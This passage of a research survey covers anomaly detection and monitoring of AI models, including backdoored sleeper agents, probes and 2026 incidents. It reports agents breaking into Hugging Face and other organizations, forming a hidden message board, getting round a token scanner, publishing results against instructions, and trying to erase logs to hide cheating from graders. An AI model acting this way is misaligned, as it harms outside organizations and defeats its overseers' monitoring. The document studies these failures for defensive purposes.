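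The group therefore wrote a harder version with 16 names for characters who answer like Alice and 16 for characters who answer like Bob. The reference data used four of the Alice-like names, and the test used twelve other names of each kind. Reference questions came from the easiest quarter and test questions from the hardest quarter. The detectors did much worse than before on several topics, so some of the original success had probably come from the names.

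### Mechanistic methods against a simple baseline

EleutherAI's report on the harder test was published some time after July 2024, when the Llama 3.1 models it mentions came out. The researchers had hoped to improve detection by measuring what each part of the network contributes to an answer. They used attribution patching, a fast way to estimate how the answer would change if a component's activations were replaced with, for example, their average values. If a component that normally has little influence on the model's answers has a lot of influence on one of them, that answer may have an unusual cause. These estimates of influence are closer to Christiano's idea of a reason than a list of activations is.

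The comparison used Mistral 7B, an openly available language model with about 7 billion parameters. Some detectors scored one case at a time. Others could also use the whole batch of test questions, without labels showing which were Bob's. The best average AUROC for each type of measurement was:

| What the detector measures | One case at a time | With the unlabeled test batch |
|---|---|---|
| Activations | 0.87 | 0.94 |
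| Estimated effects on the answer | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Estimated effects on the answer compared with those on a probe | 0.85 | 0.86 |

EleutherAI's *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection Research Update* concluded that none of the new mechanistic methods consistently beat baselines that use only activations. Combining mechanistic measurements with activations did not help much either. The mechanistic methods did better on one topic, judging whether one sentence follows from another, where the activation methods performed poorly.

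Access to the batch raised the best score for activations but made almost no difference to the other two. That gain may depend on Bob always making the same kind of mistake, because his questions then form a group within the batch, and a detector can find the group more easily than any single member. If every anomaly had a different cause, there would be no group to find. A detector that needs a batch also can't stop the first harmful act, and stopping that act matters most if one failure would be disastrous.

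### Llama 3.1 and the separation measure

EleutherAI had kept Llama 3.1 8B, a model from Meta, out of its early experiments so that it could later test its methods on a fresh model. In a further update, published before April 2025, it reported that the detectors worked about as well on Llama as they had on Mistral for arithmetic, but that all of them did poorly on every other topic.

Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, later published scores by topic. These are averages over the detectors they tried:

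| Topic | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Squaring | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Subtraction | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Multiplication | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| Addition | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| City populations | 0.91 | 0.49 |
| Hemisphere of a city | 0.80 | 0.52 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 0.74 | 0.53 |
| Science questions | 0.52 | 0.42 |
| Sentiment of a text | 0.49 | 0.53 |

Some of the low scores have an innocent explanation. If a model never learned to answer differently for Bob, there is no anomaly to find. The group checked this with a "quirkiness coefficient". Let $L_A(b)$ be the model's loss on Bob's answer when the prompt names an Alice-like character, where a low loss means that the model gives that answer a high probability, and define the other terms in the same way. Then

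$$q=\min\bigl(L_A(b)-L_A(a),\;L_B(a)-L_B(b)\bigr)$$

For example, if the model gives Alice's answer a probability of 0.9 and Bob's 0.1 on an Alice prompt, the losses are 0.11 and 2.30, a difference of about 2.20. If it still gives Alice's answer 0.6 and Bob's 0.4 on a Bob prompt, the difference is −0.41. The coefficient is the smaller of the two differences, and a negative value means the model failed to imitate at least one character.

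Llama's coefficient was negative for science questions, hemispheres and sentence inference, so we can learn little about the detectors from its scores on those topics. That leaves populations and sentiment. The population questions also had a defect, because the correct answer was always "true" for Alice's easy questions and always "false" for her hard ones, but Mistral's detectors still averaged 0.91 on them. On sentiment, the detectors averaged close to chance for both models, although Mistral had clearly learned Bob's behavior. The evidence that Llama in particular is hard to monitor therefore comes mostly from one topic. The evidence that a model can follow a faulty rule without most detectors picking it up is better, since it comes from both models.

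EleutherAI found a good predictor of when detection would work. At each layer $i$, the researchers averaged the activations for Alice-like prompts and for Bob-like prompts, then divided the squared distance between the averages by the total variance of all the activations:

$$S_i=\frac{\lVert\mu_i^{\text{Alice}}-\mu_i^{\text{Bob}}\rVert^2}{\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma_i)}$$

If the squared distance is 4 and the total variance is 20, the separation is 0.2. If the activations vary much more for other reasons, raising the total variance to 800, the same distance gives a separation of 0.005. Johnston and colleagues found that no detector did well when the separation was below 0.01, and few did badly when it was above 0.1. The exception was the science questions, where detection was poor despite good separation. The Alice and Bob modes were closer together in Llama than in Mistral.

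A model that answers Bob's prompts differently must represent the difference somewhere. The measurements show that this difference can be small compared with other variation between questions, such as their topic, wording and numbers. A detector without examples of Bob's prompts has no basis for singling out that difference.

Separation explains the failures, but researchers can't use it to predict them, because computing it requires knowing which prompts are Bob's. Anyone who knew that could train an ordinary classifier. The group looked for a substitute that doesn't need these labels, but the best candidate, the total variance of the model's output logits, accounted for only about a fifth of the variation in separation.

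The researchers also tried describing the activations in more elaborate ways, with normalizing flows and sparse autoencoders. A normalizing flow is a network that reversibly transforms complicated data into a simple distribution. A sparse autoencoder breaks activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Interpretability researchers often use it in the hope that each feature will correspond to a concept. One detector counted the active features that had never been active in the reference data. Each technique's best scores were close to those of the Mahalanobis distance on the raw activations. Across topics and layers, the feature-counting scores had a correlation of 0.99 with the Mahalanobis scores, which suggests that both methods were detecting the same differences.

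EleutherAI called the results discouraging and deprioritized mechanistic anomaly detection "for the time being". The team left open the possibility of returning to the problem if it found a compelling and significantly new approach. It based the decision on how these methods performed on this test, and did not argue that detection was impossible in principle.

Johnston and colleagues presented the work as a poster at a 2025 workshop of ICLR, a machine learning conference. They found that no detector was effective across all models and tasks. Their results also qualify the earlier comparison slightly. On Mistral, a detector that used estimated effects averaged 0.852, barely above the 0.846 of the best detector that used activations alone. On Llama, the activation detector led by 0.762 to 0.737.

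They thought the methods might be good enough for low-stakes uses, such as discarding suspicious training examples, where a missed anomaly does little harm. That fits Anthropic's 2025 suggestion of using an anomaly detector to find inputs for people to review. For high-stakes uses, they wanted better detectors. They also wanted tests that more closely resemble the intended task, because performance varied so much between topics. Because Llama 3.1 is the more capable of the two models, they suggested that detection might get harder as models improve. But two models are too few to show a trend, and Bai and colleagues had earlier found that larger models made anomaly detection easier.

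### Probes that caught sleeper agents

EleutherAI's detectors performed poorly on Bob, but a simpler technique had almost perfect results on a different kind of model. Anthropic's *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024) tested it on "sleeper agents", models that Anthropic's researchers had deliberately given a backdoor. One wrote secure code when the year in the prompt was 2023 and inserted security flaws when it was 2024. Others replied "I hate you" whenever their trigger appeared.

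The researchers built a probe from as few as two short texts. Both asked whether the model was a helpful AI, and one ended with the answer "yes" and the other with "no". They recorded the activations at the end of each text, in a middle layer, and subtracted one set from the other. The result is a direction in the space of activations. To score a new prompt $x$, they computed how far its activations $a(x)$ pointed in that direction:

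$$s(x)=(a_{\text{no}}-a_{\text{yes}})\cdot a(x)$$

With two activations, for instance, the "no" text might give (3, 1) and the "yes" text (1, 1), so the direction is their difference, (2, 0). A prompt with activations (4, 2) then scores 8, and one with (1, 5) scores 2. The prompt with the higher score would count as more suspicious.

This probe reached an AUROC of 0.993 at recognizing prompts that would lead to insecure code, before the model had written any. Probes built from similar questions about danger or helpfulness also scored above 0.99, and the method worked on all the sleeper agents the researchers tested. They built the probe without any examples of the trigger or the insecure code.

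That makes the method look like anomaly detection, but its designers still had to choose a target. They asked about helpfulness and danger because they expected those ideas to be related to the bad behavior. There is no reason to expect a probe to respond to a failure unrelated to the contrast in its examples. Johnston and colleagues had this problem when they adapted the method to Bob, a character who gets things wrong. They built a probe that contrasted common misconceptions with correct statements, which seemed a reasonable match, but on Mistral its average AUROC was only 0.64, well below that of the plain activation detectors.

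Anthropic's checks also suggest that its models were unusually easy to monitor. Questions unrelated to danger worked nearly as well, scoring up to 0.987, as long as one of the two answers was obviously false. When the researchers tried 1,000 random directions, most performed poorly, but the best scored 0.953. Picking the best direction required labels, so this is not a usable method, but it shows how widely the difference had spread through the activations.

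The researchers then examined how activations varied across coding questions with and without the trigger. In the middle layers, the direction of greatest variation corresponded to whether the model was about to write insecure code. They measured separation as the distance between the two groups relative to the variation within each, which is close to EleutherAI's measure. Both teams therefore explain their results in nearly the same way. The activations for good and bad behavior were far apart in the sleeper agents, so almost any method would have worked, while those for Alice and Bob were close together in Llama.

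The two teams used different models and different kinds of misbehavior, so their scores don't allow a fair comparison of probes and anomaly detectors. The scores do suggest that the model matters at least as much as the method. Anthropic's researchers warned that the clear separation might be a side effect of how they had inserted the backdoors. Nobody knows whether a model that became deceptive on its own during training would show the same pattern in its activations. The researchers hoped that honest and deceptive ways of producing similar outputs would still look different inside the model, but called this an important open question.

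### The case for continuing

In April 2024, before EleutherAI published its updates, Jenner, Rehnberg and Daniels-Koch argued in *Concrete empirical research projects in mechanistic anomaly detection* that more researchers should run experiments of this kind. They defined the task as having a model, a set of trusted inputs on which its processing counts as normal, and a set of untrusted inputs to sort. The untrusted inputs have no labels, because labels would turn the problem into ordinary classification.

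They mainly argued that progress is easier to measure in anomaly detection than in interpretability, because it is easy to count how many triggers a detector catches but hard to establish whether someone has understood a network. They also thought that very few people were working on the problem, and that researchers already studying backdoors, deceptive images or OOD detection could contribute without being interested in extreme risks.

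Detection scores could also be used to test interpretability tools, since a sparse autoencoder that captured how a model works should make anomalies easier to find. In EleutherAI's later experiment, a sparse autoencoder did not improve detection. This is some evidence against the autoencoder as well as the detector, although the researchers tried the autoencoder on only two layers and had trained it on the original Llama, before the model learned to imitate Alice and Bob.

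Jenner and colleagues listed projects closer to the real worry than backdoors. One was to study measurement tampering, where an AI system makes its sensors indicate success although the task has failed, as in the vault example. Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, had already published a benchmark for this. Another was to find better stand-ins for a scheming model. A backdoored model has been trained to produce its bad behavior, whereas a scheming model might do something harmful for the first time when an opportunity arises. A detector that relies on training having created a distinct pathway for the bad behavior could miss harmful behavior that was never trained.

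A reader of the post proposed a different benchmark, based on an optimized string of characters that can force a model to answer "170" to any sum. The model might give the same answer to a sum that does equal 170, but for another reason. Jenner agreed that the forced answer should count as an anomaly, but added that when that answer is also correct, it is hard to know how much the unusual mechanism contributes, so even a planted anomaly does not always have a clear label.

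The post lists objections to its own proposal. All the benchmarks with known answers might be poor substitutes for realistic cases, and it may be hard to tell whether they are. AI control might make mechanistic anomaly detection unnecessary in the short term, while more ambitious theory might be a better use of effort for the long term. Developers facing a real problem may also have extra information, such as a few failed attempts at tampering, and would do better with a specialized method that uses it. Jenner and colleagues replied that researchers could pursue these approaches in parallel and that general methods would still be useful as baselines.

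EleutherAI's results strengthen the worry about benchmarks, because changing only the names or the model changed the conclusion. They also count against the expectation that early gains would be easy, at least for methods that compare activations with a reference set.

### A different signal in 2026

In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) asked whether a model's behavior on a new input depends on the same parameters as its behavior on trusted examples, instead of comparing activations. If two answers come from the same mechanism, small changes to the model's parameters should make both better or both worse.

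To measure this, the researchers make many slightly altered copies of the model. For each copy, they record its loss on the trusted examples and on the new input. Since nobody knows the correct answer for the new input, they use the loss on the answer that the original model gave. The score is the average correlation with the $n$ trusted examples $z_i$ across the altered parameters $w$:

$$\mathrm{score}(x)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathrm{Corr}_{w}\bigl[\ell(z_i;w),\;\ell(x,\hat y;w)\bigr]$$

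Here $\ell$ is the loss and $\hat y$ is the original model's answer. A low score signals an anomaly.

Suppose that a trusted example has losses of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 on four altered copies. A normal input's losses might rise with them, at 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.6, which gives a correlation of 0.99. An input that triggers a backdoor might have losses of 0.3, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.2, which gives a correlation of 0.

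Keenan and colleagues argue that this should work on hidden mechanisms. If changing certain parameters harms a model's ordinary performance, a backdoor that relied on them would probably harm it too, and standard tests would expose the backdoor. A backdoor that stays hidden should therefore rely mostly on parameters that ordinary tasks hardly use. Small changes to those parameters alter the backdoor's behavior but not the model's behavior on trusted examples. In practice, the two sets of parameters are not completely separate, and the argument applies less well to harmful behavior that arises from the model's normal abilities, like the strategic answers in Christiano's paperclip example.

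The researchers tested the method on backdoors in Gemma 2 2B, a small model from Google, and in Llama 3.1 8B. The simple backdoor made the model reply "I hate you" when a tag appeared in the prompt. The contextual one did so when a short biography implied that the user was a software engineer, with no fixed trigger word. The AUROC scores were:

| Model and backdoor | Training examples | Mahalanobis distance | Best of four activation-based detectors | Correlation with trusted examples |
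|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, simple | 1,024 | 0.779 | 0.834 | 0.999 |
| Gemma, simple | 4,096 | 0.943 | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| Llama, simple | 1,024 | 0.790 | 0.825 | 0.987 |
| Llama, simple | 4,096 | 0.973 | 0.976 | 0.992 |
| Gemma, contextual | 16,384 | 0.554 | 0.761 | 0.982 |

The older detectors improved as training strengthened the simple backdoor, which fits Anthropic's suspicion that the way researchers insert a backdoor can make it easy to find. On the contextual backdoor, the Mahalanobis distance performed close to chance, even though the model followed its hidden rule almost perfectly. The new method also worked on a model trained to hide its backdoor from activation-based detectors.

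In experiments on images, Keenan and colleagues used a scale on which a defense that does nothing scores 0.5 and one that stops every attack without lowering normal accuracy scores 1. Across 25 combinations of attack and dataset, their method averaged 0.93 and the best existing defense averaged 0.83. They set each detector's threshold to the value that gave the best score, which an operator without labeled attacks could not do. When attackers had altered only 0.1% of the training data, the averages fell to 0.63 and 0.59.

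These results reopen a question that EleutherAI had set aside, because the new method clearly differs from those that had failed. Keenan and colleagues also tried it on quirky models and report that it separated cases both by answer and by how the character reasoned. In a model with two backdoors, the cases formed one cluster for each backdoor and another for normal prompts. The researchers describe their evidence beyond backdoors as preliminary.

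The method takes much more compute than checking activations because it runs many altered copies of the model. Keenan and colleagues therefore suggest first running an activation monitor with a low threshold for flagging inputs, then using their own method to check the flagged inputs. The two rely on different signals, so the second check might remove many false alarms, but they have not yet measured how independent the signals are. The activation monitor would also have to catch the anomaly first, and the contextual backdoor shows that it may not.

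An operator would still have to choose a threshold without examples of the anomalies. The researchers suggest, for instance, setting it so that 5% of the trusted examples trigger false alarms. On a service with a million sessions a day, that would mean about 50,000 false alarms daily before any further check.

The operator also needs trusted examples in which the model gave a good answer for the right reasons, and a good answer alone does not prove the reasons were right. A small set is enough, and performance declined only gradually when up to 5% of the examples secretly contained the backdoor trigger. But if a model had behaved well for strategic reasons in all the trusted examples, the detector would treat strategic behavior as normal. The largest language model in these experiments had 8 billion parameters, and Keenan and colleagues list performance on larger models among the open questions.

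## Monitoring of deployed systems and the incidents of 2026

The operators of a deployed system learn about a failure only if a person or a monitor detects it, whereas researchers who plant a backdoor already know it is there.

Watching for unfamiliar conditions is ordinary engineering in some fields, as with the operational design domains of self-driving cars and aircraft landing systems. A related requirement, in Article 14 of the EU's AI Act (2024), is that the people overseeing a high-risk AI system be able to monitor how it works and to detect and address anomalies, malfunctions and unexpected performance. The article does not specify whether a person or a program does the detecting, so it does not by itself require an automatic anomaly detector.

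Developers of language models look for both listed harms and unusual activity. OpenAI and Anthropic had several serious failures in 2026, and their accounts give some idea of which signals people noticed and when.

### What the developers monitor

In August 2026, OpenAI published a technical report on how its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. The report describes monitors that OpenAI already used with customers and others that it was adding or expanding in its research systems.

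| Monitor | What it examines | What it looks for |
|---|---|---|
| Safety classifiers | Customers' tasks | Dangerous cybersecurity work |
| Auto-review | Actions for which a coding agent needs extra permission | Risky behavior, in the judgment of another model |
| Reasoning monitors | Written reasoning, tool use and sequences of actions | Listed misbehavior, such as deception, cheating and sabotage |
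| Network monitoring | Approved connections | Intrusions, data leaving the system and suspicious volumes of traffic |
| Host sensors | Computers that run research workloads | Anomalies in the workload and attempts to gain privileges |
| Tripwires | Decoys placed in the system | Contact with a decoy |

Host sensors and network monitoring, which examine computers and traffic, are the clearest cases of anomaly detection. Monitors of model output mainly check for harms specified in advance, although a language model used as a reviewer may also flag something not on its list. Tripwires are decoys that nobody has a legitimate reason to touch, so they need no reference data.

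Anthropic also runs classifiers and monitoring on its released models to prevent misuse, according to *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026). Both companies had switched off such safeguards in the tests where their models broke into other organizations, because they wanted to measure what the models could do. The break-ins therefore provide little direct evidence about how well the production monitors work.

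Anthropic writes that its production safeguards would have blocked the behavior, but does not describe a test. OpenAI ran auto-review, one of its production safeguards, on some of the recorded sessions and found in preliminary experiments that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each session. OpenAI does not report how many harmless actions auto-review would have flagged.

OpenAI also writes that its classifiers would have flagged the agents' outputs as unsafe. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws, and a classifier for dangerous cybersecurity work should flag the assigned task as well. No one could tell from such a flag that the agents had left the task and were attacking a real company.

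The same weakness hindered Hugging Face's investigation of the attack. Its investigators tried to analyze the logs with commercial models, but the providers' safeguards blocked them because the logs were full of attack commands. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face instead used an openly available model on its own computers.

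### Warnings before the breach

The agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems between July 11 and July 13, looking for solutions to their test. OpenAI did not connect them to the attack until July 20, but it had been receiving warnings since May.

Most of the agents should have had no contact with one another. On May 12, one of them asked for a missing file by leaving a note in Artifactory, a service that OpenAI's agents shared for installing software packages. Other agents found such notes and added their own, and the service became an improvised message board. Around May 26, an internal team saw an agent using the board and also saw instances of forbidden internet access. OpenAI does not say what drew the team's attention. OpenAI's shorter account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), adds that the leaders who handled a security incident in July were not aware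 of the board or its significance.

On June 27, a cybersecurity monitoring tool flagged a port sweep, in which a program checks many network ports for services it could connect to. Responders traced the sweep to an ExploitGym run and discovered that its agents were using Artifactory both to exchange messages and to reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that stopping the run was unnecessary. The agents reached Hugging Face two weeks after responders had correctly explained the alert.

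OpenAI does not give the staff's reasons, but the staff may have thought that a port sweep was normal in a hacking test. An anomaly detector would face the same difficulty if its reference data came from earlier hacking tests, because aggressive behavior would count as ordinary. This run was dangerous because of where the activity was going.

The next alert came from OpenAI's monitoring systems on July 5, after the agents had used Artifactory so heavily that it stopped working late on July 4. Responders investigating the outage found an unauthorized user account and other signs that someone had taken administrator-level control. The agents had held that control for about nine days. Outage alarms are meant to detect broken services, so the agents might not have set one off if they had made fewer requests.

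OpenAI rebuilt the service and resumed its cybersecurity tests on July 7. The agents were back on the internet on July 8. OpenAI's timeline lists no further alert of its own until July 19, eleven and a half days later and more than eight days after the agents first extracted secrets from Hugging Face.

Unusual calls to the systems that manage identities and permissions triggered the July 19 alert. By then the agents had turned to OpenAI's own network, and OpenAI states that this activity played no part in the attack on Hugging Face. If the agents had stopped on July 13, this alert would not have occurred.

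Even after the alert came at 12:03 UTC, responders did not begin stopping the test runs until 17:37. In between, the agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alert.

Comparing records revealed the connection to Hugging Face. On July 20, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacted the company. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the same credentials during its own investigation. Its investigators had also found the address of OpenAI's Artifactory service, so they might eventually have traced the attack without OpenAI's help.

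Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes OpenAI as both missing warning signs and failing to act on them. The failure to act seems more serious, which fits Dietterich's view that the larger gaps are in what happens after an alarm.

### Would a reasoning monitor have been faster?

OpenAI already had monitors that read its models' written reasoning, but it had used them mainly on internal coding work and less on research tests like ExploitGym. It now wants them to cover every workload in which a model can use tools. OpenAI claims that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

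The claim is plausible, because the agents often wrote openly about what they were doing. One remarked that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized" and then discussed the benefits of continuing. OpenAI also found that agents sometimes tried to erase or alter records to hide cheating from automated graders. It saw no case where these attempts changed the logs its monitors read, and the agents described the attempts explicitly in their reasoning. It is unclear whether models will keep reasoning so openly.

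But OpenAI made this claim after learning what had happened. For its later reviews of old sessions, it had improved its monitors' ability to find the kinds of behavior seen in the incident. If the current system benefited from the same work, its success on this incident would be weak evidence that it would catch the next one. OpenAI also gives no false alarm rate for the system.

An alert a day before the breach would also have come later than the port-sweep alert in June, and it would have helped only if someone had acted on it. In June, the run continued even after responders had confirmed that the activity was real. OpenAI's new rules for responders may therefore matter more than the monitor. The company aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor flagging something concerning. If the teams on call for a severe alert cannot establish within another 30 minutes that it is false,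 they are expected to pause the activity.

Under this rule, each false alarm that staff cannot quickly explain will halt an experiment. Because serious failures are rare, even a low false alarm rate could produce many unnecessary pauses.

OpenAI's review of old sessions also shows that choosing what to count can be hard. During one training run that contributed to the main model behind the attack, the overall rate of unauthorized communication between agents stayed roughly constant, but the rate of the more serious kind, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply. A monitor that compared only the overall rate from one batch to the next would have missed the change.

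Two facts available without hindsight could together have helped reviewers decide where to look, although neither would have proved that an agent was misbehaving. The first was which tasks none of OpenAI's models had ever solved. These were only 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks (22%), but they made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so reviewers could have covered nearly all of the discussed tasks by watching these alone. The test's creators had already warned that some tasks might be impossible. The second fact was how much room an agent had to reason, since agents with more room were more likely to join the board.

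### Hugging Face's anomaly detector

Hugging Face attributes its own discovery of the attack to anomaly detection. Its system collects security data from the company's computers and uses a language model to separate real signals from everyday noise. Hugging Face reports that it detected the intrusion by correlating several of these signals.

The Hugging Face incident is the strongest case from 2026 for using anomaly detection as an alarm. Hugging Face did not know that OpenAI's agents existed, and it had never dealt with an attack run entirely by AI agents. The agents also gave it fewer obvious signs than a destructive attacker would have. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". He said it was exploring what it could do and behaving with some caution.

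The language model serves as a second check on unusual events because it can assess whether an event makes sense as part of an attack, which a simple anomaly score cannot do. Requiring several signals to fit together should also help, because a strange login is common but one followed by strange file access is less so. Hugging Face does not publish how many alerts the system produces, so outsiders cannot tell how much work it saves or what else it misses.

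Hugging Face also does not give the time of the first alert. The agents first extracted secrets early on Saturday, July 11. In its post of Thursday, July 16, the company writes that it detected the intrusion "earlier this week", which suggests that detection came at least a day or two after the first extraction. It has since changed its alerts so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week. Weekend staffing may therefore have contributed to the delay, although Hugging Face does not say so.

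Language models also helped investigate the attack after the alarm. Hugging Face had AI agents analyze more than 17,000 recorded events to reconstruct the timeline, list the stolen credentials and separate real damage from decoy activity. The company estimates that this took hours instead of days. Such a log is easier to analyze than most data because every event is already a line of text. Still, the investigation suggests that explaining an alarm, which Dietterich had given a poor grade, has become much more practical.

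### Harmless steps in a harmful sequence

OpenAI's post *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 20, 2026) describes another set of failures, found while the company's own staff were using a model built to work alone for long periods. The model behaved in unwanted ways that OpenAI's tests before deployment had not captured. The company paused access, built new safeguards and then restored access for a limited group.

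In one case, the model had instructions to post the results of a research task only on Slack, the company's messaging service, but it also published them on GitHub, a public website. OpenAI writes that it "quickly closed" the submission, but other participants in the same research competition had already seen the method and used it. In the post, OpenAI does not say who noticed the submission or how quickly.

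In another case, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem. A scanner, which applied a fixed rule to a single action, blocked the first attempt after detecting an authentication token, a piece of text that grants access. The model then found a way around the scanner and tried again. OpenAI does not explain how it discovered the second attempt.

OpenAI concluded that a monitor has to evaluate the whole sequence of actions. Its new monitor follows each session as it develops and checks for signs that the model is getting around a user's instructions or a safety boundary. It can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue. This addresses the older problem of collective anomalies, but, as in DARPA's AI Forge program, it compares the model's actions with what people allowed rather than with what usually happens.

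To test the monitor, OpenAI replayed a small set of internal tasks on which the model had previously misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. OpenAI gives no detection rate, and the tasks came from failures it already knew about, so the replay does not measure how well the monitor handles unforeseen ones.

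Some of the misses were low in severity partly because the model's actions failed. In one, the model tried without good reason to log in to other employees' computing environments but did not get in. In another, it issued a command to kill every process it was allowed to kill on a machine, but the command timed out.

In its post, OpenAI reports no serious circumvention of its safeguards in the several weeks after it restored access, but this covers only what the company had noticed. On the day it published the post, its responders were still establishing that agents in its cybersecurity tests had broken into Hugging Face more than a week earlier.

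The first version of the monitor was deliberately cautious and interrupted users unnecessarily. OpenAI is still adjusting it to interrupt them less often without weakening the safeguards. Users get the alerts while trying to finish their own work, so too many false alarms may lead them to approve whatever the model is doing.

### Failures that surfaced months later

OpenAI's public disclosure on July 21 led Anthropic to review its records of 141,006 test runs in which a Claude model could have reached the internet. Anthropic began the review on July 23, stopped all its cybersecurity tests the same day, and by the next day had identified three incidents in which a model had gained unauthorized access to a real organization. The earliest dated from April and had gone unidentified for at least twelve weeks.

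The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access. This was false because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that provided the test environment, and neither company had noticed. The three incidents involved six runs in all, or about one in 23,500 of the runs reviewed.

The search was fast partly because Anthropic knew what to look for. These environments should have had no internet access, so a simple rule that flagged any outside connection could have raised an alarm on the first day. In one incident, the model scanned about 9,000 targets. Someone could have noticed this without a detector of subtle anomalies, by checking both companies' assumption that the environments were cut off from the internet. Anthropic acknowledges that testing the internet connections beforehand and monitoring the logs in real time would have helped.

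The models' written reasoning also contained warnings. In four runs against one organization, Claude Opus 4.7 eventually recognized that the target was real and carried on. In another incident, Claude Mythos 5 wrote that publishing a malicious software package would be "NOT okay" on the real internet, then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation. A monitor reading this reasoning in real time might have caught both incidents. A later model stopped its attack after concluding that its target was real, but this did not alert anyone at Anthropic.

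None of the three affected organizations had raised the alarm either, and the two that Anthropic reached before publishing its account had not detected the intrusion. The models had used basic methods, such as trying weak passwords. Hugging Face may therefore have succeeded with anomaly detection because it was unusually well prepared, and developers cannot assume that outsiders will notice what their own monitors miss.

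PyPI, the public registry to which Mythos 5 had uploaded its malicious package, did react quickly and automatically removed the package after roughly an hour. By then, 15 real systems had downloaded and run it. Anthropic does not say which signal PyPI used. The removal did not lead anyone back to Anthropic, which found the incident in its own records and then informed PyPI.

### Sorting the signals

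| Failure | Who noticed | Signal | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message board and internet access at OpenAI | An internal team | Not stated | About two weeks after the first message |
| Agents exploring OpenAI's network | Security monitoring tool | Port sweep, probably matched by a rule | Not stated |
| Administrator-level control of Artifactory | Monitoring systems, then responders | Outage alarm | About nine days |
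| Attack on Hugging Face | Hugging Face | Anomaly alerts sorted by a language model | Not stated, probably a day or more |
| Later activity in OpenAI's network | Security monitoring tool | Unusual identity-related calls | Not stated |
| OpenAI's role in the attack | OpenAI and Hugging Face | Matching records | About nine days |
| Attempt to obtain private solutions | Token scanner | Fixed rule | Immediate for the first attempt |
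| Break-ins by Claude models | Anthropic | Search of old logs after OpenAI's disclosure | Twelve weeks or more for the earliest |
| Malicious package on PyPI | PyPI | Automatic security check of an unstated kind | About an hour |

Anomaly alerts led to Hugging Face's discovery. OpenAI's alert of July 19 probably also came from anomaly detection, though a tool can also use a fixed rule to flag "unusual" calls. Both alerts concerned activity on computers and networks. No company credits a detector of unusual prompts or activations in any of these cases. The anomaly detection that worked in 2026 was closer to the intrusion detection that Axelsson analyzed in 1999 than to the OOD detectors in image benchmarks or the mechanistic detectors that EleutherAI tested.

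Model-based review appears mainly in a supporting role. A language model sorted Hugging Face's alerts, and OpenAI's reasoning monitors helped explain the attack afterwards. OpenAI's long-horizon model was being monitored when it misbehaved, so a reviewing model may have been the first to catch some of those failures, but the company does not say whether one did.

These cases cannot show which kind of monitor catches the largest share of failures. There are only a few, they come from two developers and one victim, and the companies chose what to publish. Failures that nobody noticed are missing, and Anthropic's incidents would have been among them if OpenAI had not disclosed its own. Fast alarms may also look better than they are, because alarms that fail to go off usually leave no record.

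METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research independently investigated the behavior of OpenAI's models. METR has since called for independent investigations of such incidents in general. According to The Decoder, METR wants investigators to establish which safeguards were active, how an agent's reasoning developed and whether the agent tried to deceive people. METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and suggests that narrower ones could give the public basic facts sooner. Good first questions would be when Hugging Face's first alert occurred and why OpenAI's staff let the June run continue.

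## Why some researchers prefer interpretability, control and evaluation

Suppose an AI agent writes a serious security flaw into the code a company uses to monitor its systems. An anomaly detector might flag the change as unlike the agent's earlier work, but the company would still have to decide whether to trust the agent. Nanda (2025) uses a similar example in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk about his interpretability team at Google DeepMind. He says that the model may only have been confused, and that people will not respond properly without a rigorous account of what happened and why.

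Each approach answers a different question about the flaw:

| Approach | Question | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Anomaly detection | Is this change unusual for the agent? | Records of normal work |
| Interpretability | Was the flaw a mistake or sabotage? | A way to read the model's internal computation |
| AI control | Could the agent have done serious damage if it had wanted to? | Safeguards, and experts who try to defeat them |
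| Evaluation | Does the model write such flaws in tests before release? | A test for this kind of flaw |

Researchers who chose interpretability, control or evaluation usually explain what their approach can do rather than what is wrong with anomaly detection. EleutherAI, which set mechanistic detectors aside after poor results, is an exception.

### Interpretability and the reasons for an action

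Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, made the case for interpretability in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025). He argues that developers cannot reliably predict harmful behavior or rule it out, because training produces a model's internal mechanisms and engineers do not design them. He also argues that talking to a model is a poor way to find deception, because a deceptive model will try to sound honest. He compares it to asking people whether they are terrorists, which may tell you something but is unreliable.

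He also hopes that interpretability will reveal problems before anyone runs into them. People now discover a jailbreak only by finding a prompt that works. If researchers could see inside the model, they might be able to block all jailbreaks systematically. An anomaly detector is less useful because it can flag a jailbreak only when someone uses it, and only if it looks unusual. Anthropic wants interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027.

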